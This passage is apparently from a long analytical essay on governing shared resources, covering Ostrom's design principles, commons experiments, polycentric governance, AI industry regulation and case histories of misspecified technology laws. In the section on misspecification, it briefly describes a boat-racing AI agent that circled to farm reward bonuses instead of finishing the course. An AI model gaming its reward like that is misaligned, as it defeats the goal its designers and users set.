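| Strongly negative | 1 |

That makes 24 out of 33, or 73%, supportive. Cox and two co-authors extended the review to 91 studies in 2010 and again judged the principles well supported. They also split three of the principles in two, for example by separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource. African herders often know exactly who may graze where in a normal year, and who may use a neighbour's land in a drought, though no fixed line on the ground would show these rights.

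Many of these papers cover one or a few places. One of the more useful compares two forests in Nepal that had similar users and were in the same ecological zone. In Jyalachitti, a local group took over the forest in 1992 and made its own rules, and the trees grew back. Dhulikhel remained a government forest, where users had no way to express their views on the rules, and its condition was getting worse. But the two forests also differed in their penalties and their ways of settling disputes, so the comparison cannot show which principle accounted for the different outcomes.

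Larger samples help with that problem but bring others. An analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries found that people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and that forests were in better condition where this monitoring took place. This fits the fourth principle, but the causation could also run the other way, since people may take more trouble to guard a forest if it is still worth guarding.

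Anderies, Janssen and Schlager, who had all worked with Ostrom, acknowledged that very few studies since her original comparison had systematically tested her eight principles on a large set of new cases. Most had looked for some of the principles in one setting, found them and concluded that one or two seemed to have helped. Even if a researcher records only whether each principle is present or absent, there are 256 possible combinations, and each may work differently in a fishery than in a forest. No existing collection of cases comes close to covering them all.

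In 2016, Jacopo Baggio and colleagues studied combinations of the principles in 69 cases from irrigation, fishing and forestry. They found that the principles tend to occur together in particular patterns, and that which ones matter depends on the resource. Studying combinations suits the evidence better than counting principles, but with 69 cases across three sectors, most combinations are rare or missing.

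Coding is a weakness in all of this work. Researchers usually extract their data from case studies that other people wrote for different purposes and in different formats. If a case study never mentions penalties, the village may have had none, or the author may not have been interested in them. Coders also have to decide whether a boundary is "clear" or a dispute procedure "cheap", and they may be more likely to say yes if they know that the fishery survived. Having several people code each case and discuss their differences makes the results more consistent, but it cannot recover what the original author left out.

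The database may overrepresent lasting institutions. Ostrom did include failures, contrary to the common complaint that she studied only survivors, but anthropologists are much more likely to study a system that has lasted 500 years than one that fell apart in five, and many groups never organised at all. Some of the principles may also result from long survival. A community that has survived for centuries has had time to appoint monitors and win recognition from the government, even if neither was the reason it survived. Ostrom thought it unlikely that any list of principles could be both necessary and sufficient for success. She claimed only that a group meeting most of them has better odds of surviving shocks, and that a group meeting none will probably fail fairly soon.

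Most of the evidence also comes from places where monitoring is easy. In one irrigation system in Peru, neighbouring farmers take their water on the same day, so each farmer is in the next field when his neighbour finishes his turn. Anderies and colleagues deny that only small, remote communities can be robust, but they concede that in their simplest lasting case, the users and the providers are the same people and see one another every day. Companies that train AI models in private data centres are much harder for rivals or regulators to monitor.

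## Laboratory experiments on commons rules

No two villages differ in only one rule, so researchers can rarely tell from field studies what a single rule achieved. In a laboratory, they can give a rule to some groups, withhold it from others and compare the results. Elinor Ostrom began doing this with the economists James Walker and Roy Gardner, using a simple game about a shared resource.

### The standard game

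Eight players sit at separate terminals. In each round, every player receives 10 or 25 tokens, depending on the experiment, and divides them between two uses. A token in the first pays a fixed 5 cents, like time spent working for a wage. A token in the second, the common pool, pays less as the group puts more tokens in. Players can't talk, and after each round they learn the group's total but not who invested what.

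If the group puts X tokens in the pool in this game, the extra return on each token, compared with the fixed 5 cents, is proportional to 72 − X, so the group's total gain is proportional to X × (72 − X). The gain peaks at 1,296 units when X is 36. Above 72 tokens, the players would earn more by leaving the pool alone.

Standard theory predicts that each player will invest 8 tokens, for a total of 64. The group then gains 512 units, about 40% of the best possible. A player with 8 tokens in the pool has no reason to add another, because it would earn about 8 units but reduce the return on each of that player's other 8 tokens by about 1. At a total of 36, however, another token would earn about 35 units and reduce its owner's other earnings by only about 5, because other players would bear most of the loss.

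With 10 tokens each, real players achieved 37% of the best possible yield, close to the prediction. With 25 tokens each, a group could put up to 200 into the pool, and the average yield fell to −3%. The prediction was the same for both versions, so it was far too high for the second.

The prediction that each player would invest 8 tokens was also wrong, as individuals rarely did so. According to Ostrom, some said afterwards that they had invested more whenever the pool had just paid over 5 cents a token and less whenever it had paid under 5 cents. As a result, yields repeatedly rose and fell. Peter Deadman programmed simulated players with similar rules of thumb, and their yields followed the same pattern. People can evidently overuse a resource without calculating their best strategy.

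### Talk, fines and agreements

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, tested what happened when players could talk, fine one another, or both. In theory, talk that costs nothing and binds nobody, which economists call "cheap talk", should change nothing, because a player who would gain by overusing the pool would still gain by overusing it after promising restraint. Nobody should pay to fine another player either, because the person paying would bear the whole cost and the benefit would be shared by the group.

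Both predictions failed. The table gives the results for the 25-token game, including a later experiment in which groups could choose their own fines.

| Condition | Share of best possible yield | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| No talk, no fines | −3% | – |
| Talk before every round | 62% | – |
| Fines set by the experimenters, no talk | 39% | Gains wiped out |
| One discussion, then fines set by the experimenters | 85% | 69% |
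| Groups that agreed on their own fines | 93% | About 90% |
| Groups that could have done so but did not | 56% | – |

Talk worked even better in the 10-token game, where yields came close to 100%. Players used the discussions to work out the best joint strategy, promise to follow it and scold anyone who broke that promise. They couldn't identify the culprit, but a remark such as "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon" was often enough. Players broke their agreements 5% of the time with 10 tokens and 13% with 25, where they had more to gain from doing so.

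A player paid a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine someone, who then lost 10 to 80 cents. Players imposed more fines when the fee was low and when the fine was large relative to the fee. Most fines hit people who had overused the pool, but a few looked like revenge. Players who had been fined sometimes fined those who had invested little, apparently suspecting them of having imposed the earlier fine.

In the experiment with self-chosen fines, the researchers brought back experienced players and let them meet to set their own rules. Four of the six groups agreed on a joint investment plan and a scale of fines. Those groups broke their agreements 4% of the time, while the two groups without an agreement defected 42% of the time.

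This result fits the design principle that users should take part in changing their rules, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of choosing the fines. Nobody assigned the groups to agree or disagree, so the four that reached an agreement may have been more cooperative to begin with. These players had also played before and had talked about their plan, and six groups is a very small sample.

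The evidence that communication helps is more consistent than the evidence that fines do. *Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) reports on a richer game from Arizona State and Indiana universities, in which players moved figures around a screen to collect tokens. Communication again worked better than penalties. In *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, Cason and Gangadharan (2016) found that letting players punish one another did not raise cooperation or yields, whether or not they could also make informal agreements. Informal agreements worked significantly better than punishment.

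### A weakly enforced limit in Colombia

In all of these experiments, the players decided whom to fine. *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (Cardenas, Stranlund and Willis, 1999) instead tested a rule that outsiders imposed and enforced. In 1998 the researchers ran a game with 112 people from rural Colombia who depended on local forests for wood. In groups of eight, the villagers each decided how many months a year, from zero to eight, to spend gathering firewood, knowing that this would erode the soil and spoil everyone's water.

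If all eight players chose one month, the best choice for the group, each earned 645 points. If one of them switched to eight months, that player earned 891. Purely selfish players would each end up choosing six months and earning 155.

Every group first played at least eight rounds without talking. Then nine groups got three minutes to talk between rounds. The other five still could not talk but now faced a government-style limit of one month. Each villager had a 1 in 16 chance of an inspection in any round, and an offender lost 100 points for every month over the limit. The expected penalty was only 6.25 points for each month over the limit, which Cardenas and colleagues chose because enforcement in such places is usually weak. Even so, standard theory predicted that selfish players would go from six months to five and earn 73% more.

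| Average per villager | Last three rounds before the change | First three rounds after it | Last three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months in the forest, with the limit | 4.13 | 2.60 | 4.13 |
| Months in the forest, with talk | 4.40 | 3.70 | 3.54 |
| Earnings, with the limit | 403 | 537 | 366 |
| Earnings, with talk | 369 | 455 | 470 |

The limit worked very well at first, with villagers spending less than two months in the forest on average in the first round. They went back to their old level as they discovered how weak the enforcement was and realised that others were breaking the limit too. The groups that talked made a smaller improvement but kept it.

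Cardenas and colleagues concluded that the limit had crowded out cooperation, meaning it had weakened people's willingness to hold back for the sake of others. They measured this willingness by the gap between the months a villager chose and the months that would have earned that villager the most, given what everyone else chose. The gap fell from 3.53 months just before the limit to 1.66 at the end.

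The gap between the villagers' choices and the most profitable choice shrank even though villagers were back to gathering wood for 4.13 months, because the threat of a fine had lowered the most profitable choice by nearly two months. If villagers had cared about their neighbours as much as before and had also taken the fine into account, they should have gathered less wood than before.

On this account, the limit led villagers to see taking more wood as a gamble on escaping inspection rather than as harm to their neighbours, and to see protecting the water as the government's job. Cardenas and colleagues suggest that involving local people in a regulation might prevent this by reminding them that cheating is more than a game against the government. They also cite research by Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee in Switzerland, where residents were about twice as willing to accept a nuclear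 waste site when nobody offered them compensation.

The experiment clearly shows that the limit lost its effect, but gives weaker evidence of why. Villagers who ignored such a small expected fine would also have ended up at 4.13 months, and would have scored as more selfish on the measure. One of the five groups also behaved very differently from the rest, earning 641 points a round at the end, almost the maximum. In the other four, earnings fell from 373 points a round before the limit to 296. If everyone was taking five months, fines would explain only about 25 points of that fall. These four groups therefore probably overused the forest more than before, which supports the crowding-out account, though the sample is small.

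Across the nine rounds that Cardenas and colleagues analysed, villagers under the limit spent slightly less time in the forest than those who could talk (3.40 months against 3.53) and earned almost as much, so the argument against the limit depends on the decline continuing.

No group had both the limit and a chance to talk, a combination that Cardenas and colleagues recommended testing. The combination matters because Ostrom thought small fines worked in villages partly by reassuring people that their neighbours were obeying. In the Colombian game, villagers knew who had been inspected but not whether that person had paid a penalty, so the fines could do little to reassure them.

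### Shocks on a simulated canal

The forest and the token pool stayed the same during play. In *Environmental variability and collective action*, Anderies, Janssen and colleagues (2012) instead let groups settle into their own practices and then made the environment less predictable.

Groups of five students shared a simulated irrigation canal for 20 rounds. Each round began with 40 seconds of text chat. Each player then decided how many of their 10 tokens to spend on maintaining the canal. The canal's condition fell by 25 points per round and rose by one point for each token spent, so no one could maintain it alone. At 45 points or below, it carried no water. Finally, players had 50 seconds to open and close the gates to their fields. Players upstream got the water first.

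If the five players shared the water equally, each could earn 15 tokens from crops, or 75 in all. If those upstream took as much as they could use, the first three would earn 59 tokens between them and the last two would earn nothing. But players who got no water had little reason to help pay for the canal, and those upstream needed their contributions.

After round 10, the researchers varied either the wear on the canal or the water supply, by a little or a lot. The table shows how many tokens each group earned per round, with its share of the best possible earnings in brackets.

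| What varied after round 10 | Groups | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wear, slightly (15 to 35 points) | 5 | 75.0 (77%) | 80.2 (82%) |
| Wear, greatly (10 to 80 points) | 6 | 77.2 (79%) | 70.7 (79%) |
| Water, slightly (25 to 35 cubic feet a second) | 5 | 77.2 (79%) | 73.9 (79%) |
| Water, greatly (20 to 40 cubic feet a second) | 5 | 79.1 (81%) | 69.9 (77%) |

Large shocks significantly reduced earnings, but they also reduced the most a perfectly cooperative group could have earned. Groups facing heavy wear earned the same share of that maximum as before, so on average their cooperation held up better than the fall in earnings suggests.

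Groups varied widely around these averages. Anderies and colleagues found that the groups that coped best understood the system better, as measured by a quiz. Quiz scores had no detectable relationship with performance while conditions were stable. Groups that shared crop earnings more equally in the first ten rounds also did better in the last ten.

The best and worst groups both faced slight changes in the water supply. The best group had quickly agreed that everyone would pay five tokens a round, just enough to offset the usual wear, and that the players downstream should get water too. In the worst group, the player in the fourth position never paid anything and was content to keep the unspent tokens and go without water. The last player got hardly any water, complained more and more, and stopped paying in some rounds. Maintenance was falling short by round 9. By round 14 the canal had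 stopped carrying water, and the group never got it working again.

Another group failed because it misunderstood how the canal worked. Facing heavy wear, its members decided in rounds 11 and 12 that paying nothing was the best strategy. The neglected canal then failed when a large shock hit in round 14. The group averaged 27% on the quiz, compared with 55% for all groups facing the same conditions.

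These patterns are plausible, but the researchers assigned the shocks, not the quiz scores or the willingness to share. Their conclusions about coping come from a regression with ten explanatory variables and only 21 groups, so the size of each effect is very uncertain.

### How far to trust the laboratory

The main advantage of these experiments is that they assign groups to rules at random. In Colombia, the groups that would later get the limit and those that would later talk chose almost the same number of months beforehand, 4.32 and 4.39, so differences between the villagers are unlikely to explain the later results. Mexico City's driving ban covered the whole city at once, so nobody could make such a comparison there.

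A rule tested in isolation may not have the same effect elsewhere. Even in the token game, imposed fines worked far better when players had talked once beforehand. In 2016, Anderies and colleagues warned against treating institutions as isolated causes, because rules, people and their surroundings shape one another over time.

The stakes are also small. The students on the simulated canal earned an average of $21.66 for about 70 minutes, including $5 for turning up. The Colombian villagers earned an average of 7,884 pesos, slightly more than a day's minimum wage. That is a lot for an afternoon but very little compared with the value of a season's catch in Mawelle.

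A more important limitation is that players can break the rules but have almost no way around them. A Colombian villager wrote a number on a slip of paper, and any inspector who checked it saw what she had written. She could not send a cousin to gather the wood, bribe the inspector or ask a politician for an exemption. In Kane's terms, the game allowed evasion but not avoidance. If it had offered loopholes, players would still have had little time to find them in a session of about two hours. Even the rules that fail in such games face fairly limited opposition, so a rule that succeeds in one may still fail in Mawelle.

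Laboratory experiments can also make cooperation look harder than it is. Players usually choose in private, so they can't build a reputation as they would in a village where everyone can see what the others do.

The experiments provide little evidence on whether people adapt faster than rule-makers revise the rules. The Colombian villagers returned to their old habits after only about nine rounds, but the experimenters kept the same limit and the same odds of inspection. A real forest agency could have noticed the change and sent more inspectors, or let the villagers talk.

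## Comparative studies of governance with many centres of authority

Outside the laboratory, several authorities often make rules for the same people, whereas players in an experiment face rules set by a single experimenter and have nobody else to appeal to. The Ostroms argued that having several authorities can work better than control from one centre, partly because overlapping authorities can contest one another's decisions.

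### What makes governance polycentric

In 1961 Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren studied American metropolitan areas, where cities, suburbs and special agencies each ran some of the public services. They called this pattern polycentric, meaning that it had many formally independent centres of decision-making. One could only find out case by case whether the centres worked together well enough to count as a system. Ostrom later admitted that the three had neglected the role of shared rules. In 1972 he defined a polycentric order as one in which many independent elements adjust to one another "within a general system of rules".

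McGinnis (2016), in *Polycentric Governance in Theory and Practice*, distils the many later definitions into six features:

1. Several authorities can each make decisions for some group.
2. Their areas of responsibility overlap.
3. They adjust to one another, usually without one side giving way completely.
4. They often set up new joint arrangements.
5. An orderly pattern results.
6. People get each public service at the scale that suits it, and keep the ability to govern themselves.

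The last two features are outcomes. If a system counts as polycentric only when it produces order and efficiency, then polycentric governance can never fail. McGinnis uses a separate term, "proto-polycentric", for systems that have the first four features, whether or not they produce order and efficiency. These are the systems whose performance researchers can test.

Decentralisation is a looser idea than polycentricity. A national government that hands its schools to the regions has decentralised, but it may be able to take them back later. McGinnis would call a federation fragmented rather than fully polycentric if all its parts nest neatly under one national authority.

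Authorities can also overlap without adjusting to one another. Blomquist and Schröder, in *Seeing Polycentrically*, call this a "polycentric mess". California's San Joaquin Valley may be an example. Ayres, Edwards and Libecap (2017), in *How Transaction Costs Obstruct Collective Action*, count 63 separate management plans for the valley's groundwater, although they think a single plan would deal better with the effects that wells have on one another.

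### Why several centres might cope better

If people adapt to rules faster than one authority can revise them, several authorities might do better by trying different rules at the same time and copying what works. Each is also closer to the people it governs, so it may notice sooner when they change their behaviour. But authorities can learn from one another only if they face similar problems and can see one another's results.

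A second authority can also act as a backup. The political scientist Martin Landau argued around 1970 that duplication, which reformers usually treated as waste, makes complex organisations less fragile. A backup works best when the authorities fail for different reasons. If two regulators rely on the same safety test, a company that learns to game it can get past both.

Several authorities may be harder to capture than one, since anyone who wants to bend the rules has more officials to win over. People who are badly treated may also be able to leave one authority for another. *The Delegation Dilemma* (Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis, 2026) shows that the threat of leaving restrains a leader only up to a certain group size. In its model, members share a fixed cost and a leader makes the decisions. If the leader exploits a member, that member may notice and leave, which raises everyone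 else's share of the cost, including the leader's.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that members share a cost of 120 each round and that the leader gains 10 by exploiting one of them for a round. The exploited member then has a 50% chance of leaving for good, and each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The leader's expected loss in later rounds is 12.9 in a group of seven, which exceeds the gain, but only 9.6 in a group of eight, so exploitation becomes profitable. This is because losing one member adds less to the leader's share of the cost in a larger group. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that audits, legal penalties or members leaving together could deter the leader of a larger group from exploiting members.

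### Police departments in American cities

In the 1970s many reformers wanted to merge small American police departments into large ones, expecting better service at a lower cost. Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this in Indianapolis, Chicago and St. Louis by comparing similar neighbourhoods that had departments of different sizes. Other researchers repeated the work in Grand Rapids and Nashville. Neither group found a case in which a large centralised department did better across several indicators than smaller ones serving similar neighbourhoods. *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System* describes the findings as undermining the popular belief that only consolidation could provide such services effectively.

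A further study covered 80 metropolitan areas. Police departments rarely duplicated services for the same people, so there was little of the waste that reformers complained about. Areas were more efficient when many separate departments ran patrols. They were also more efficient when only a few organisations ran services such as radio communications and crime laboratories. The best size therefore depended on the task, which is a better argument for polycentric governance than the idea that small is always good.

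Comparing similar neighbourhoods makes the result more credible, though people who choose to live in a small suburb may differ from city residents in ways the researchers could not control for. The studies measured how well departments served the public, and they provide little evidence on whether many departments are harder to outwit than one.

### Groundwater in California

Groundwater is a better test, because every pumper has a reason to take more than a fair share. Blomquist (1992), in *The Evolution and Performance of Groundwater Management Institutions in Southern California*, followed eight basins in and around Los Angeles. Local users had set up working management in seven of them.

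The pumpers developed their rules by trial and imitation. In the small Raymond Basin, the city of Pasadena sued all the other pumpers. The 1945 judgment gave everyone's rights equal priority, then cut total pumping to what the basin could safely yield. Three neighbouring basins adopted versions of this solution between 1961 and 1973. In 1975 the California Supreme Court overturned a ruling that applied the same approach in another basin, so pumpers in the Chino Basin had to design a more complicated settlement, which a court approved in 1978.

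Orange County's pumpers taxed pumping instead of limiting their own rights, and used the money to refill the basin with imported water. They did borrow one idea from their neighbours, a line of wells that inject fresh water along the coast to keep the sea out, but changed the design to suit their own basin.

Blomquist judged the seven basins on seven criteria, including cost, fairness and adaptability, and found that all performed well. No pumper had ever been penalised for breaking the rules, even in basins where the rules had been in force for almost 50 years. The eighth case, along the Mojave River, failed. A water agency, some upstream pumpers and their lawyers spent ten years trying to copy the court solution used elsewhere, but they antagonised others without reaching a solution. Blomquist blamed such failures on applying a formula, or on acting before users agreed that they had a problem.

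These are impressive results, but a list of eight basins near Los Angeles is a poor guide to how often users manage this. Ayres and colleagues looked at all 445 groundwater basins in California:

| How users govern the basin | Basins | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Landowners can pump without limit | 309 | 69% |
| Weak management plans | 105 | 24% |
| Courts have defined each user's rights | 31 | 7% |

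Many of the basins without limits are in remote areas that may not need them. But 20 of the basins with weak controls or none were severely overdrawn, so freedom to set up local institutions does not mean that people will do so in time. Ayres and colleagues found that agreement was less likely in larger basins and in basins with more users or more varied ones.

The successes also have other explanations. Langridge and Ansell (2018), in *Comparative Analysis of Institutions to Govern the Groundwater Commons in California*, point out that large pumpers often wrote the rules themselves, which helps to explain why they obeyed them. They also promoted imported water as an alternative to using much less. An authority that can bring in plenty of water has an easier job than one that must make everyone cut back. Many small pumpers gave up after the court cases, although the spread of the city was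 driving them out anyway.

According to Langridge and Ansell, the court solution based each user's right on the highest amount they had pumped continually over five years after the overdraft began. Once pumpers in other basins knew this, they had a reason to pump more before anyone went to court, which is the kind of problem Lucas described.

Langridge and Ansell compared two groundwater basins on California's central coast with similar land use and populations. In Santa Paula a court had defined each user's rights, while in the Pajaro Valley the legislature had created a public agency. The agency worked more with other authorities and took a broader view of its task, but groundwater levels still fell. Rights were clearer in Santa Paula, but its managers worked less with others, which limited their options. Langridge and Ansell concluded that neither arrangement had fully solved the problem.

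Long-lasting rights can also make it harder to adapt later. UCLA says Los Angeles County's many water authorities have adapted well so far, but warns that fixed pumping and storage rights may stop them from storing enough water for droughts.

### Irrigation in Nepal

Farmers built and run many of Nepal's irrigation systems, while the government runs others. In the 1990s, Wai Fung Lam compared the two kinds on the physical condition of their canals, how much water reached farmers at the far end, and crop yields. After allowing for differences in the environment, he found that the farmers' systems did significantly better on all three. Later work with a database of 229 systems again found that the farmers' systems performed better.

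The farmers met every year, appointed monitors and penalised people who broke their rules. The comparison is good evidence for the value of local knowledge and of letting users make rules. It is weaker evidence for having many overlapping authorities, because it compares two kinds of manager, each in charge of its own canals. Farmers may also have built their systems in places where cooperation was already easier, and controlling for the environment would not account for that.

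### What researchers have not measured

Baldwin and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Research on Polycentric Governance*, reviewed 179 empirical articles published between 2006 and 2020, mostly on subjects such as water and climate policy, and examined 112 of them closely. Some systems adapted well to shocks, while others were ineffective or made things worse. The table shows how many studies supported some of the claims about polycentric governance.

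| Claim | Studies that support it |
|---|---|
| It gives people room to experiment and learn | Nearly 12 |
| It lets local users make rules that suit local conditions | At least 3 |
| It builds up a stock of successful adjustments over time | None examined this |
| It is costly to take part in and coordinate | At least 12 |
| It weakens accountability | At least 8 |
| It can exclude marginal groups | At least 7 |
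| Powerful actors can manipulate it | At least 4 |

These numbers don't show which effects are most common. Few of the studies were designed to test any of the claims, and only 33 stated a hypothesis. Researchers also tend to choose cases that interest them.

A more serious gap is that most of the studies covered two years or less, too short a time to see participants learn a rule, find a way round it and face a revised version. Baldwin and colleagues also found that researchers paid little attention to the setting, such as a country's property law, and so could seldom explain why an arrangement worked in one place and failed in another. The claim that several authorities keep up with strategic adaptation better than one remains largely untested.

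The few longer studies have mixed findings. Lobster fishers in Maine could change their rules when they saw the results, and their system held up better than the one in Nova Scotia, where such feedback was weaker. On Australia's Great Barrier Reef, by contrast, a polycentric system changed in small steps that left it less able to cope.

### Shopping for the weakest authority

Participants who have a choice of authorities can also get around the rules by forum shopping, which means taking a question to whichever authority is likely to give the most favourable answer. The American banks that move forbidden business to foreign subsidiaries are doing this. David Mahattea did it in Mawelle when he turned to his member of parliament for permission to build more nets.

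Whether extra authorities help or hurt depends on how their decisions combine. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of winning over each of five regulators, who decide independently. If it needs approval from all five, its chance of success is about 1 in 3,000. If it needs only one, its chance is 67%. So the argument about capture holds when each authority has a veto, but forum shopping is a danger when approval from any one of them is enough.

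The calculation also assumes that the company's chance of winning over each regulator is independent of the others. A company with enough money, expertise or political influence may win over all five for the same reasons. In the extreme case, where either all of them give in or none does, its chance is back to one in five and the extra regulators add no protection. McGinnis regards unequal power as a built-in problem, because small groups with a concentrated interest find it easier to organise than large, scattered ones. A large company can afford to attend every extra forum, while a residents' group may not be able to. He proposes making it easier for weaker groups to organise and stopping established players from shutting out new ones. Baldwin and colleagues, however, found at least two studies suggesting that polycentric governance can help prevent capture by aligning different interests.

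Requiring everyone's consent protects against capture, but it also makes useful reforms harder. McGinnis's example is American health care, which grew out of many separate programmes for particular groups. Some of these duplicate one another, others conflict, and some needs go unmet. People who already have good coverage are often reluctant to risk it for a simpler system. A polycentric system can therefore make small repairs quickly but large changes very slowly. Defenders reply that coordination may become easier as people get used to working together, and that the benefits can outweigh the difficulties.

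When several authorities share a task, each can blame the others if it goes badly, and voters may not know whom to remove. The studies suggest that whether this happens depends on how new bodies fit in with existing ones. Stating clearly who must act first would help, but it would also remove some of the overlap that was supposed to provide a backup.

### How well the AI industry fits

States, national governments and AI companies already each hold some authority over AI, so the practical question is whether they adjust to one another or leave gaps that developers can use.

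The case for a polycentric approach is mostly theoretical. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, claims that different authorities can more quickly find rules that suit local conditions, and that scattered veto points make central manipulation harder. *A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human-AI Coexistence* (2026) proposes dividing oversight among developers, the organisations that use AI, regulators and the public, so that it does not depend on "a single fragile layer". *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) likewise predicts that overlapping authorities will provide resilience through redundancy.

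Harré supports his case with examples such as ICANN, which has coordinated the Internet's domain names since 1998 with the participation of governments, companies, technical experts and civil society. ICANN is a useful example of global coordination, but Internet companies have a strong reason to stay in a shared naming system, since people could not find their websites otherwise, and AI developers have no such obvious reason to follow safety rules. Harré also concedes that returns to scale in AI development may concentrate power unless institutions are designed to prevent it.

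Only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models. That should make agreement easier, judging by California's groundwater basins, where large numbers of users were an obstacle. But the people pumping the water were the main ones who would suffer if a basin ran dry, and they paid for its management and received most of the benefit. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on people who had no part in building it, so developers have less reason to restrain themselves than the water users did.

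Size also changes the effect of a threat to leave. In Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' model, the threat protects members from their leader, who does not want to lose them. When a very large company might leave, a government may soften its rules to keep the jobs and tax revenue. Companies are only partly mobile, since data centres are expensive to move and customers stay where they are. A rule that applies wherever a model is sold is harder to escape than one that applies where it is trained, because a company could avoid the sales rule only by giving up the market.

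Experimenting with different rules is also riskier when harm crosses borders. A bad rule in the Raymond Basin would have hurt mainly the people who pumped there, but if one country's weak rules allow a model to cause a disaster, people in countries with better rules may suffer too. Blomquist and Schröder suggest a way to divide the work between fixed procedures and experimentation. People who treat drinking water have almost no room for error, so they must follow the same tested procedure every time, while those who manage the level of a lake have room to experiment. In AI, that might mean common minimum rules for the most severe risks and local variation in the other rules. *The Digital Gorilla* similarly proposes international coordination on existential risks and basic rights, with room for countries to differ on the rest.

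Someone still has to set and enforce the common minimum. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) expects governance to remain spread over many bodies and acknowledges that national interests may diverge. Interests conflicted in a similar way, on a smaller scale, along the San Gabriel River in Southern California, where upstream pumpers could leave too little water for those downstream. A 1965 court judgment guaranteed the lower area a minimum flow each year, and representatives of both areas have overseen the judgment together. No single court could impose such a settlement on AI developers and governments in different countries.

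## Case histories of technology laws, from recording devices to AI

Governments have started regulating AI without waiting for an international agreement. The European Union and several American states have passed laws on the most capable models, and the US government restricts exports of the chips that developers use to train them. Lawmakers wrote similar rules for earlier technologies, and some are old enough that their weaknesses are now apparent.

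### Covering too much or too little

One common weakness in legal rules is reliance on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, calls such rules misspecified, a term taken from AI research. In 2016, for example, researchers at OpenAI trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points, assuming that it would score by finishing the course quickly. Instead, the agent drove in tight circles, crashing into other boats and occasionally catching fire, to collect the same bonuses again and again.

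The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's imaginary ban on vehicles in a park shows how a law can go wrong in a similar way. If the ban exists to protect visitors from diesel fumes, it is overinclusive, because it also keeps out electric cars. If it exists to stop loud music, it is underinclusive, because visitors can still carry in speakers. Nobody can tell whether the ban is misspecified without knowing its purpose, and people may disagree about what it is.

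Some laws are misspecified from the start. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars. Its definition of an autonomous vehicle also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, so the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The problem was a drafting mistake, since nobody had gamed the law and cars had not changed since it passed.

Other laws go wrong later, because people adapt to them or because the world changes. Distinguishing these causes matters because they need different remedies.

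### A weapon that stops short of a full orbit

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars its members from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. In November 1967, less than a month after the treaty took effect, US defence secretary Robert McNamara announced that the Soviet Union was probably developing a weapon that would enter a low orbit and come down before completing a circuit. He explained that an ordinary intercontinental missile climbs to about 800 miles, while the new weapon would fly at about 100 miles, low enough to avoid some American warning radars, and fire a braking rocket about three minutes before it hit its target (McNamara, 1967, *News Conference of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara*).

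McNamara denied that this broke the treaty. He said the Soviets had agreed not to put warheads in full orbit, and this was only a fraction of an orbit. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* accepts that reading and describes the Soviet Union as exploiting a loophole, which would make the case a clear example of strategic adaptation.

The dates do not fit that account well. The Space Review's *FOBS, MOBS, and the reality of the Article IV nuclear weapons prohibition* puts the start of Soviet development in 1962. Hughes reported in *Tests of Soviet Fractional Orbital Bombardment System (FOBS)*, a State Department intelligence memo, that the United States first detected tests in December 1965, over a year before the treaty opened for signature. McNamara thought Soviet planners wanted to destroy American bombers at roughly 40 bases before the crews had enough warning to take off. The weapon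 was therefore a response to American bombers and radars. The Soviet Union continued a programme it already had, so this was not strategic adaptation to the treaty.

The treaty may have affected how Moscow described the weapon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The FOBS of War*, Moscow treated the conflict with the treaty as mainly a matter of semantics and claimed that the system would never complete an orbit. In a mid-1960s briefing later released by the NRO, the US spy-satellite agency, American officials had already predicted that Moscow would call its orbital rockets compatible with a 1963 UN resolution against bombs in orbit.

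US officials disagreed about whether the treaty had the loophole McNamara described. The day after his announcement, Edward Welsh, the executive secretary of the government's space council, objected that the treaty does not mention a "full orbit". He argued that a spacecraft is in orbit as soon as it is high and fast enough to circle the Earth, so launching one with a nuclear warhead would break the treaty even if it came down early. Spurgeon Keeny, a White House adviser, thought McNamara had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reason. Nothing suggested that the tests had carried nuclear warheads, and the negotiators had wanted to stop countries from stationing weapons overhead in peacetime, not to ban missiles that pass through space in a war. Keeny advised saying less about full orbits, because the Soviet system could clearly make several.

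In Keeny's view, the treaty worked as its negotiators intended. The Space Review takes a similar view and adds that a narrow reading of the treaty suited the United States, which was planning nuclear-armed interceptors that would also enter space.

The Soviet Union deployed 18 launchers from 1968. By then the Americans were introducing a new kind of radar, under development for years, that could detect such an attack. Changing the rule took much longer. The 1979 SALT II treaty, reproduced in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, bans systems for placing nuclear weapons in orbit, "including fractional orbital missiles". It also forbids both sides from circumventing its terms. The United States never ratified it, but Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* records that both governments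 promised to respect its limits, a commitment the Americans withdrew in 1986.

### A recording law that missed the computer

The Audio Home Recording Act of 1992 settled a long argument between record companies and the makers of recording equipment. The Act let consumers copy music for private use. In return, anyone who made or imported a digital audio recorder had to pay a royalty and build in a system that blocked copies of copies. Authors Alliance's *I Made You a Mixtape (Secs. 1001–1010)* (2026) gives the royalty as 2% of the sale price, with a minimum of $1 and a maximum of $8 per device.

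Congress expected digital tape recorders to become a standard household appliance, but they never caught on in America. In the late 1990s people began keeping music on their computers. The MP3 format shrank a music file to about a twelfth of its size with little loss of quality, so people could download songs over the internet. In 1998 a company called Diamond released the Rio, a portable player that held about an hour of music and could take files only from a personal computer. The record companies sued, arguing that the Rio was a digital audio recorder and had to follow the Act.

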